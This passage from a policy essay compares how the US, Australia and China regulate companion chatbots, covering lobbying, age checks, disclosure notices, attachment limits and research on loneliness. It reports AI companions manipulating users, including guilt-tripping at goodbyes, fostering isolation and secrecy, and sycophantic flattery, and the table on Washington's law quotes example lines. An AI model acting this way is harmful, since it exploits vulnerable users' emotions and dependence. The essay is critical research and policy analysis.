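They conflict more directly over GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In September 2025, days after his parents sued, OpenAI announced that it would move some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. A parent could see this as an overdue safeguard, but for an adult who relied on GPT-4o for comfort, it meant that the companion might disappear in the middle of a painful conversation. Limiting the switch to minors would have spared that adult, but only if OpenAI could reliably tell which users were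 minors.

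## Australia and China: two other ways of making the rules

In the United States, companies, bereaved parents and chatbot users compete to influence the legislators who write the rules. Australia had the industry draft its own rules for companion chatbots and gave a regulator the power to reject them. In China, the internet regulator wrote the first draft. The three countries' rules treat emotional attachment differently, but the way the rules are made explains only part of the difference.

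### How the Australian industry writes its own codes

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes on online material that is illegal or unsuitable for children. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, may register a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". Companies must follow a registered code. If a draft falls short, the Commissioner can impose a mandatory standard instead.

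In July 2024 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked five trade associations to draft codes that would keep children away from pornography, extreme violence and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) names Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Roblox among its examples of the associations' members, but no company that specialises in companion AI.

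Inman Grant's threat to write a standard was credible because she had already done so in an earlier round of codes, on material such as child sexual abuse. The British government's threat over loot boxes was weaker because it would have needed Parliament to pass a law. But Australia's Parliament can strike down a standard, whereas an industry code does not go through parliamentary scrutiny, as eSafety explains. Inman Grant therefore has some reason to accept an adequate code over a stricter standard that might not survive.

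### What changed before registration

The associations were due to submit their codes in December 2024. They twice asked for more time, partly to take account of Australia's new age limit for social media accounts, and submitted their drafts in February and March 2025. In April Inman Grant told them she was not inclined to register any of the drafts.

According to eSafety, she objected that the drafts relied on parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default. Several important codes had no age assurance, so companies could not be sure the protections would reach children. The drafts also did too little about chatbots that simulated sexual interactions with children. She had raised similar concerns about earlier drafts since October 2024.

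The associations submitted revised codes in May. Everingham's *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* reported that Inman Grant agreed to register three of them, covering search engines, hosting services and internet providers, but wanted further commitments before registering the rest. According to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, one of her main remaining complaints was that the measures on companion chatbots did not cover companion features inside social media and messaging services.

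This gap resembled the exemption for built-in chatbots in several American state bills. It would have suited Meta, a member of one of the drafting associations, but it may have been an accident of the codes' structure, since the Act divides the industry into eight sections and most stand-alone AI services belong to a different section from social media. The associations submitted new drafts on 4 July, and the codes that Inman Grant registered on 9 September 2025 closed the gap.

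The industry did not get the codes it first proposed, but drafting them still gave it some advantages. It wrote the first version, and the companion rules did not take effect until March 2026, 20 months after the Commissioner's request. Inman Grant described the codes as "drafted by industry, for industry" in eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. She also said many major services already followed some of the practices the codes required. Google and OpenAI had likewise supported American rules they already largely followed.

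### A rule about content

A company that adds a chatbot to its service must assess the risk that children will use it to generate sexual, extremely violent or self-harm material. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages before giving them access to that material. A lower-risk service can instead use technical measures to stop its chatbot from producing the material. Companies can check ages with photo identification, facial age estimation, a credit card, a parent's confirmation or software that infers age from other data. A button marked "I am 18 years or older" is no longer enough. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, adults keep full access to legal content, although they may have to prove their age.

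These rules are meant to protect minors, but they set no general limit on attachment. A companion chatbot that tells a 13-year-old it will be lonely without her probably complies, as long as it avoids sex, violence and self-harm.

In March 2026 Inman Grant said companions were "developed with emotional manipulation in mind", according to Cyber Daily's *AI giants face fines of $49.5m if tech isn't child-safe* (2026). She estimated that 200,000 Australian children, about 8%, had used one. But the codes depend on Australia's classification scheme, which sets age ratings for films and games, and her request to the associations was about restricted material. The law had focused the codes on content before anyone began drafting, so their omission of attachment is weak evidence of lobbying.

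### The first demands for answers

The Commissioner started questioning companion companies before the new codes took effect. On 23 October 2025 she issued legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they kept children away from explicit and self-harm material. A company that failed to answer risked fines of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Board Stewardship's *Australia Issues Legal Notices To AI Firms Under Online Safety Act*.

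Within days, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. The notice may have contributed to the decision, but the company was also facing American lawsuits and regulators. The notice was a demand for information, not a finding that the company had broken the rules.

The Commissioner can order a company to comply with a code, and a company that disobeys can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million per breach. Meta could easily pay that, but few companies that specialize in companion AI could.

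### Parliament takes up dependence

The Australian government has since proposed rules that go beyond restricted content. Its draft Digital Duty of Care Bill, published in September 2026, would make online services responsible for reducing foreseeable harm to their users. The government allowed comments of up to five pages but, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Exposure Draft—Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), did not plan to publish them, so the public cannot see all of the lobbying in Australia either.

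Some of the opposition was public. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the US government objected to "rigid, one-size-fits-all platform design requirements". This objection served the interests of American technology companies, whether or not they had asked for it. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for the partly industry-funded Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, criticised the bill's broad definitions in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*. They also warned that regulators could use the bill against encryption and predicted that a private right of action would produce frivolous lawsuits. Australia's conservative opposition rejected the first draft, arguing in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill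 it’s current form* that it threatened free speech and journalism.

The clause on companions came from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament. In June, Chaney (2026) had been campaigning to add AI chatbots to the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Her amendment to the bill was milder, since children could still use chatbots. It expanded the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct to include any chatbot designed to simulate emotional intimacy with children and encourage them to depend on it in place of human relationships. The government supported the amendment and the lower house passed it, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

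Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. It covers chatbot providers and gives them specific duties to under-18s, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. If the Act retains Chaney's wording, Australia now has an attachment rule for minors that could apply to any design that meets the definition. Oregon's law instead lists particular behaviours, such as trying to make a minor feel guilty for leaving. A broad duty is harder to evade, but it is also harder for a company to know when it has complied.

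The first powers under the Act took effect in December 2026. They cover apps that create fake nude images and companies that ignore removal notices, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

### China's draft of December 2025

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI that imitates human personality and interacts with users emotionally. They covered companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026). The main provisions on attachment were unusually direct:

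- Companies could not make it a design goal to replace human contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted.
- Companies had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction.
- A pop-up had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.
- A companion could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave.
- Minors needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services, and guardians could limit time, block characters and prevent spending.
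- Companies had to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and could not offer them simulations of their relatives.

If any user expressed a clear intention to commit suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Most of these rules covered adults, which is the largest difference from American law. California's SB 243 requires a break reminder every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors, while the Chinese draft required one after two hours for everyone. The draft's rule on leaving would have covered a coercive reply such as "No, you're not going" to a user of any age. American legislators have also paid much less attention to older people, who may be lonely and could mistake a simulated relative for a real one.

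The same draft would also have increased surveillance and censorship. A company cannot assess every user's dependence without closely monitoring private conversations. The draft banned content that endangered national security or involved illegal religious activities, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Rules that protect a lonely adult from a manipulative companion might therefore also prevent that person from talking to it about religion.

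### From the draft to the final measures

The public could comment on the draft until 25 January 2026. The CAC and four other agencies adopted the final measures on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July, 200 days after the draft came out. The measures are legally binding on companies, although they are still called "interim".

Under the final measures, companies must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launching it. They must do so again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. These thresholds, unchanged from the draft, are fairly low for a successful app. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users shortly before its bankruptcy.

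The final measures also bar companies from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits, as Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reported. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) discusses emotional dependence among other risks. Companies must follow the adopted wording, which may differ from the draft on details such as the two-hour reminder.

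The scope of the rules appears to have changed. The draft covered AI that had "emotional interaction" with users, while Xinhua describes the final measures as covering "continuous emotional interactions". The word "continuous" could help a company argue that the rules do not cover a friendly customer service bot. American trade associations have similarly tried to narrow the definition of a companion chatbot.

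According to Latham & Watkins, the CAC issued the draft alone but the final version with other agencies, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Both have an interest in the growth of Chinese AI. MLex's *China issues rules for companionship AI with tiered oversight* quotes the phrase "prudent and inclusive" from the final framework. Chinese officials have long used this phrase for a fairly light approach to new industries. The added agencies and the wording are consistent with a compromise between controlling the industry and promoting it, but they don't show what companies asked for.

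Chinese regulators do not usually publish the comments they receive on a draft, so outsiders can see much less of the lobbying than in California. Companies had reasons to comment. For example, MiniMax, which runs Talkie abroad and a similar app called Xingye in China, was about to list its shares in Hong Kong when the draft appeared.

An earlier case suggests that criticism can have some effect. In April 2023 the CAC's draft rules on generative AI required output to be true and accurate. After companies and academics objected, the final version, which six other agencies co-signed, required only effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public.

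### Do weaker lobbies mean stricter attachment rules?

The table compares the procedures with how each treats dependence. "Open resistance" means methods that companies can use in public.

| | US state laws | Australian codes | Australian duty of care bill | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the first text** | Legislators, sometimes using an outside group's draft | Trade associations | Government | Internet regulator |
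| **Who approves it** | Legislature and governor | eSafety Commissioner | Parliament | Five government agencies |
| **Open resistance** | Testimony, advertising, ballot measures, lawsuits | Weak drafts, requests for more time | Submissions, pressure from a foreign government | Comments on the draft |
| **Limits on attachment** | Mostly for minors | No general limit | For minors, in the lower house's version | For all ages, in the draft |

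Companies' influence seems at first sight to explain the pattern. The industry wrote the Australian codes, which have no general limit on attachment. Chinese companies had the fewest ways to resist in public, and the Chinese draft had the broadest limits.

Comparing Australia's codes with its later bill is more informative than comparing either with China, because the country and its speech law stayed the same. Trade associations wrote the codes, which covered content. Parliament wrote the bill, and its lower house added provisions on dependence within weeks of the draft's publication, despite opposition from industry's allies. But the codes had a narrower legal basis, and the harms of companion chatbots had received another year of public attention by the time the lower house voted. The change in who wrote the rules might therefore have made little difference by itself.

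China's government also had its own reasons to restrict companions. It has limited minors to about three hours of online games a week since 2021, and it required companies to publish loot box odds years before most other countries did. Weak public lobbying may have made the companion rules easier to adopt, but a government that already controlled how long teenagers play games would probably have wanted to regulate how long people talk to a chatbot anyway.

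Differences in speech law could produce much of the same pattern. Even without industry lobbying, a California law limiting what a chatbot may say to adults about affection would face a First Amendment challenge. Chinese companies have no comparable way to stop a national regulation in court. Australia's constitutional protection of speech is narrower and mainly covers political communication, so its Parliament has more freedom to regulate companion AI than an American legislature does.

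The American laws are the best evidence that rules on emotional attachment can pass despite strong public lobbying. Most of the state laws on companion AI include measures against emotional dependence in minors, and California adopted its limits after two years of heavy lobbying.

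## What the cases predict for disclosure, minors and attachment rules

The table compares the earlier cases and adds Washington State, which passed an unusually detailed ban on manipulative companions in 2026.

| Case | Strongest proposal | What industry offered or backed | Result | What shifted the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette labels, US, 1964–65 | Warning of death on packs and in advertisements | A label written by Congress | Mild warning on packs only | Congress overrode the agency |
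| Loot boxes, UK, 2019–26 | No sales to children | Voluntary principles | No new law | Doubt about cause; a regulator short of staff |
| Social media, US, 2022–26 | Federal duty of care | Age checks by app stores | No federal law, but a settlement that limits teenagers' use | Jury verdicts and the threat of larger penalties |
| Chatbots, California, 2025–26 | Near-ban on companions for minors | Notices, then a joint ballot measure | Limits on attachment for minors | Lawsuits, a ballot threat and the governor's promise of a new bill |
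| Chatbots, Colorado, 2026 | Duties that reach characters inside social media apps | Exemption for built-in chatbots | Duties reach those characters | A Senate committee's amendment |
| Chatbots, Washington State, 2026 | Ban on manipulating minors, with a right to sue | Narrower definitions and less liability | Ban and right to sue | Young people's deaths and the governor's support |
| Pre-emption, US, 2025 | Ten-year block on state AI laws, which industry wanted | Exemption for some child-safety laws | No law | Opposition from both parties |
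| Chatbots, Australia, 2024–26 | Mandatory standard, later a duty of care | Codes it drafted itself | Codes on content, then a duty of care | A regulator that could reject drafts; a new bill in Parliament |
| Chatbots, China, 2025–26 | Limits for users of all ages | Not public | Binding measures | The government's own priorities |

Companies usually offered a notice, a voluntary code or a tool for parents. They did best where nobody could force a decision, as with loot boxes in Britain, and made concessions when a jury, a ballot or a regulator could force one. The table probably understates what lobbying achieved, because it omits bills that died before anyone outside the legislature noticed them.

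### Why companies accept notices

A notice requirement is cheap to meet, and a company can easily prove it has complied. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), a comment from a free-market think tank, called the notice and the suicide protocol far more concrete than any attempt to regulate a chatbot's tone.

Companies can prefer a broader notice rule to a narrower one. Washington's bill first required a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. CCIA (2026) complained that this test was ambiguous. The final law requires every companion to identify itself as artificial at the start of a conversation and every three hours, or every hour for minors. This rule covers more companies but leaves less room for dispute over when a notice is required. OpenAI has added prompts to ChatGPT that suggest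 a break during very long conversations, according to Madhyamam's *OpenAI adds “take-a-break” prompts to ChatGPT, aims to curb emotional over-reliance*.

### Do notices and reminders work?

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of a notice so far. The researchers analysed the answers of 2,610 adults who had been in a real dispute with someone. Each discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and three groups saw a banner throughout the chat. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with users when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement harms relationships and wellbeing.

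The table gives the difference between each group and the group without a label, in standard deviations.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Wish to use it again | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Adds a warning about agreement | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
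| Adds a warning about harm | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

No figure in the last two columns differs reliably from zero. The plain notice, which is the kind most laws require, had no measurable effect on any outcome. The stronger warnings made people slightly less keen to return, which gives companies a reason to resist them, but did not make people much less susceptible to the flattery. Three of the seven researchers now work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, yet their findings do not support the rule their employers find easiest.

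The experiment is a limited test of companion laws because it measured advice about a dispute after a single chat, whereas attachment grows over weeks. The stronger warnings could also still have had a small beneficial effect, of up to a fifth of a standard deviation, on people's belief that they were right.

A notice that a chatbot is not human may do little because most users already know this. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" for people who know that a chatbot cannot care about them and feel attached anyway. In a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, and that confiding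 deepens attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen that attachment. It could also distress someone who feels that the chatbot is their only support.

The paper's most serious warning is that a reminder might encourage a suicidal user to try to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. It cites one young person's final message, which expressed that wish. A single case cannot establish that a reminder has this effect, and the paper mainly calls for research on when to show reminders and how to word them.

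Notices probably help people who are unsure whether they are talking to a person. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Yidan Yin and two colleagues in which AI-written replies made people feel heard, but less so when the replies were labeled as AI. Young children and some older people may be unsure more often than the adults in these studies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats disclosure as a basic safeguard that may not be enough on its own. Washington's law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, which addresses deception more directly than a notice does.

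Break reminders have even less evidence behind them. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists many ways to interrupt a user, including a message after 20 minutes that asks whether to continue. But no published trial with companion users appears to have tested the hourly or three-hourly reminders in state laws.

The intervals between reminders may be too long to matter for most people. Character.AI's users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the app. Someone who used it for that long would never see a three-hourly reminder, even if they chatted in one sitting, and would see an hourly one twice at most. Heavy users would see more reminders, and they may be the ones who need them.

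California's default time limits for minors should have more effect, because they end the session. If companies share the records, researchers could test this from July 2027 by comparing 17-year-olds, who will have these limits, with 18-year-olds, who will not.

### Who gains from rules for minors

Rules for minors pass first because bereaved parents campaign for them, courts give states more room to protect children, and most adult users have no reason to object. Washington followed this pattern. Sanford (2026) reported in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* that Governor Bob Ferguson requested the chatbot bill and made it one of his priorities. The House passed the bill 74–21 and the Senate 43–5.

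Companies that sell age checks gain customers from rules on minors. OpenAI gains an advantage over small app makers because it already estimates its users' ages, while they have to buy a check, rely on an age signal from an app store, or turn minors away. CCIA told Washington legislators that companies might decide it was safest to exclude minors, even from services that are useful to them.

A few words in a law determine how far it pushes companies towards age checks. Washington's special duties apply only if a company knows that a user is a minor or directs its chatbot to minors. Reason Foundation argued that this wording would push companies to verify ages. But Pincus, who publishes a privacy newsletter, welcomed the same wording in written testimony, *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, because it avoided age verification.

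Pincus has the better argument. Under this test, a company with a general-purpose chatbot has fewer duties if it never learns a user's age, so it has a reason not to ask. As Pincus also pointed out, a 14-year-old who never mentions school then has no protection from manipulation. A law can protect more children by requiring companies to find out users' ages, but adults then have to prove theirs.

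Extending the protection to everyone would avoid that choice. Pincus and several researchers asked Washington's legislators to do so, partly to protect older people and people with mental health problems. The change would have moved one clause to another part of the bill, and companies would not have needed any information about age. The legislature kept the clause limited to minors. Adults in Washington get the notice, the suicide protocol and the rule against claiming to be human, and they are still covered by general consumer law.

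That leaves out most users, since minors held only about a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts. Shi and colleagues add that people become dependent on general-purpose chatbots without intending to, and cite company reports that about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. Among people assigned open-ended conversations in the 28-day ChatGPT study, the preference for discussing personal matters with an AI rose by 9.5%, and the preference for discussing them with a human fell by 5.4%.

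Shi and colleagues propose that chatbots notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and that regulators cap how much a chatbot remembers of such conversations. The experiment on warning labels gives reason to doubt that the notifications would do much. A cap on memory would change the product itself, and companies would fight it harder than they would fight notifications.

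### Why limits on attachment are hard to write and expensive to obey

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure dependence on AI, so legislators have little established work to adopt. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing measures poorly matched participants' own reports of feeling dependent. Of 15 design features, only validation had a different effect on how dependent and non-dependent participants used AI. This gives some support to rules against flattery, though people who already feel dependent may seek more validation.

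Making a companion less affectionate does not always make users less attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. Attachment was highest at moderate levels. A company that toned down its clingiest character might therefore make it easier to bond with. The paper adds that growing attachment is not necessarily a bad sign, since healthy human relationships also deepen after the novelty fades.

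*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how much a limit might reduce use. The researchers randomly gave 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a general assistant based in Singapore, either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one, both using the same model. Over 18 days, the warm persona raised the number of exchanges by 24.2% and total time by 10.6%. Among users who began their first session by socialising, later sessions rose by 49.4%.

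On these figures, a company that had to switch from a warm persona to a neutral one would lose about a fifth of its exchanges and about a third of the affected users' later sessions. That estimate is high for most attachment rules, which restrict guilt or romance but not ordinary warmth. With fewer exchanges, the company would also spend less on computing. But users of the warm persona created 12.3% more files, so some of the extra use was productive. One of the researchers works for the company behind Agnes.

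### Washington's ban on manipulating minors

Washington's original bill, *House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2025), required companies to "prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques" with known minors and gave three examples. The final text, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), lists eight examples. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) pointed out that California's SB 243 contained no comparable ban.

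The table pairs each technique with a message that might break the rule. Two of the messages come from the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, and the rest are invented.

| Technique in the law | Possible example | Where a dispute could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a return for support or companionship | "Come back tonight if you feel sad" | Kind advice can use the same words |
| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | "Nobody is as clever as you" | What counts as excessive, and who designed it |
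| Mimicking romance | "I'm in love with you" | Whether a love story the user asked for counts |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | Few difficulties |
| Output designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance | "Your friends don't understand you" | Whether anyone designed it |
| Encouraging secrecy from parents or trusted adults | "Don't tell your mum about us" | Few difficulties |
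| Discouraging breaks or suggesting frequent return | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Whether it is a tactic or just a sentence |
| Soliciting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | "I'll forget you unless you upgrade" | An ordinary advertisement for memory escapes |

The rule on breaks may cover the tactic that kept people longest in the farewell study, a tactic Oregon's law probably misses. But the rule applies to statements "designed to" discourage breaks. Nobody writes a language model's individual sentences, so a company could say that the model produced the line by chance. To rebut that, a plaintiff would need training records or internal tests showing that the company wanted such replies, or at least kept them because they worked. The rule on simulated distress does not contain the word "designed", so the conversation itself could be enough evidence.

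The most important change to the ban was from "prohibit" to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit". Under the original wording, a single clinging sentence from a model might have broken the law. Under the final wording, a company can defend itself by showing that it trained, tested and filtered the model properly. The change helps companies, but it also reflects a technical limit, since no company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a banned sentence. The same bill already used "reasonable measures" for sexual content.

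CCIA's January letter, on the identical Senate bill, helps gauge the industry's influence. CCIA wanted a narrower definition of a companion and objected to the phrase "personal or emotion-based questions". Legislators removed the phrase but replaced the test with a broader one, which covers any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. Zweifel-Keegan warns that the new test could cover even a shop's chatbot if the company uses it to build loyalty. CCIA also wanted a specific list of prohibited conduct. Legislators added more examples, but the word "including" leaves the list open.

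Washington's final law applies to companies that offer or control access to a chatbot, and no longer to those that only develop one. An earlier version exempted chatbots used specifically for education. The final exemption covers only narrow tools that support a curriculum and offer no open-ended companionship, so a companion company cannot avoid the law by adding a few lessons.

CCIA also failed to remove the link to the state's Consumer Protection Act, under which the attorney general and private plaintiffs can sue. Courts can award actual damages and triple them up to a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq. But private plaintiffs can sue only for injury to their "business or property", so a parent could try to recover subscription fees but would struggle to get compensation for a child's distress. Unlike Oregon's law, Washington's sets no minimum award per violation. The law takes effect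 on 1 January 2027, so no court has interpreted it yet.

### How far the analogies hold

Tobacco is a poor guide to how harmful companions are. Nicotine is addictive, and many long-term smokers die from smoking. But research on companions is new, and its results conflict.

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik assigned some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot users ate more meals alone, even though they enjoyed the conversations.

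Smaller trials found little effect either way. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika for three weeks with people who played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming, which counts against comparing companions with nicotine.

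The 28-day ChatGPT study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of the type of conversation or voice on loneliness or dependence. All 981 participants used ChatGPT, so the study could not compare using a chatbot with not using one. This may be why its result differs from the French one.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends largely on what it replaces. In a two-week trial with 296 new university students, those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary (UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). A student who chats with an AI instead of a classmate may lose something that a student with nobody to text would not.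 Osmonbekov reports that loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older people in a New York pilot programme.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in studies that follow users for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing about a year later, through less contact with other people. But only 439 people completed the second survey, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for so many dropouts. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but not the reverse.

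The industry may be partly responsible for how thin the evidence is. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking and mental health, only two of them on addiction. They blame this partly on the industry's hold over academic research and partly on the difficulty of measuring such harms. The search did not cover psychology journals, where researchers might be more likely to publish this work.

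People who compare chatbots with tobacco can reply that they are comparing lobbying methods, and that the products need not be equally harmful. Food companies have used similar arguments about products people need to live. A product can also help many users while one of its features harms some of them. A ban on replies that make teenagers feel guilty for leaving would take nothing from users who find the conversation comforting, and Flourish, the wellness app in the farewell study, already does without such replies.

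A stronger objection is that general-purpose chatbots have lawful uses, such as homework help and translation. A rule that drives teenagers away from ChatGPT deprives them of these benefits, while a smoking ban deprives them of nothing comparable. This counts heavily against access bans and mandatory age checks, but much less against rules on specific behaviour, because a chatbot can help with homework without telling the user it will be lonely.

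Loot boxes are a better comparison for rules of that kind, since a company can remove them and keep the game. Chatbots are harder to inspect, but a regulator with a modest budget could repeat the farewell audit every year and set a maximum rate of violations. A maximum rate would suit chatbots better than a demand for perfection, because they occasionally produce bad replies.

Social media is the closest case to companion AI as a business, and some of the companies are the same. But chatbot companies may face liability sooner. Section 230 probably protects them less, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product rather than from other users. Character.AI settled Megan Garcia's case about 15 months after she sued, while states that sued Meta in 2023 waited until 2026. A small companion company, however, might be unable to pay much.

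### Attention and liability as a rival explanation

Public attention and the fear of lawsuits might explain these outcomes better than lobbying does. Washington's 2026 session is close to a test of this, because the same legislators considered several AI bills within a few weeks. CCIA opposed HB 2157, a broad bill on "high-risk" AI systems (CCIA, 2026), but registered its position on the chatbot bill as "Other". The chatbot bill passed easily. HB 2157 failed, as did proposals on algorithmic pricing and training data, according to Sanford.

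Legislators had read about deaths and lawsuits linked to chatbots, while the failed bills had no comparable stories behind them. The details of the chatbot law also fit an explanation based on attention better than Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Under his account, companies should do best on the technical definitions, but in Washington the definition became broader.

The test is imperfect because the bill on high-risk systems would probably have affected more kinds of business and drawn more opposition. CCIA may also have chosen not to oppose the chatbot bill because it expected the bill to pass. If so, attention changed the lobbying as well as the votes.

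Liability is even harder to separate from lobbying. Meta and OpenAI both changed position after lawsuits, but legislators decide who can sue and for how much, and companies lobby over those rules, as they did in California. A company that loses the argument over a chatbot's behaviour can still gain a lot by limiting who can sue it.

### Six predictions

The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to come true.

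1. By 31 December 2027, at least five states beyond the fifteen that trackers listed by September 2026 will pass laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI (85%). Such a rule is cheap for companies and easy for legislators to support, and lawmakers in at least 27 states introduced chatbot bills in 2026. Fewer than five new laws would refute the prediction.

2. During 2027, no more than one state will pass a law that bans simulated romance, excessive flattery or guilt at parting for adults as well as minors (80%). Adults have no organised group asking for such a law, some would oppose it, and it would face a harder constitutional challenge. Two such laws would prove the prediction wrong.

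3. By 31 December 2027, a company or trade association will ask a federal court to block at least one state's limits on what a companion may express to minors (75%). These limits cost more than notices and are easier to attack as restrictions on speech. Washington's and Oregon's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and NetChoice has often sued over similar social media laws. The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI supported California's law and may not want to be associated with such a suit. The prediction fails if nobody files one.

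4. Congress will not pass a law before 31 December 2027 that stops states from enforcing stricter chatbot rules for minors (90%). Companies failed to win broader pre-emption twice in 2025 under a Republican Congress, and even the White House has proposed leaving child safety to the states. A signed federal law that overrides such rules would refute this, whatever protections it offered in exchange.

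5. Before the main duties in California's SB 1119 begin on 1 July 2027, a state legislator will introduce a bill to narrow or delay some of them (70%). OpenAI has already signalled that it wants changes, and amendments to definitions or audit rules attract less attention than the original law did. The legislature's public record will show whether anyone introduced such a bill.

6. If researchers repeat the farewell audit by the end of 2027, using accounts that state an age under 18 and at least five popular apps that admit them, at least one app will answer more than 10% of goodbyes with guilt, distress or an attempt to stop the user leaving (65%). Games companies often ignored loot box rules when nobody checked, and the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used it was 13.5%, though that figure covered more tactics. The prediction fails if every app stays at or below 10%.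 That would suggest that the new laws, or the threat of lawsuits, had changed how companions treat minors.
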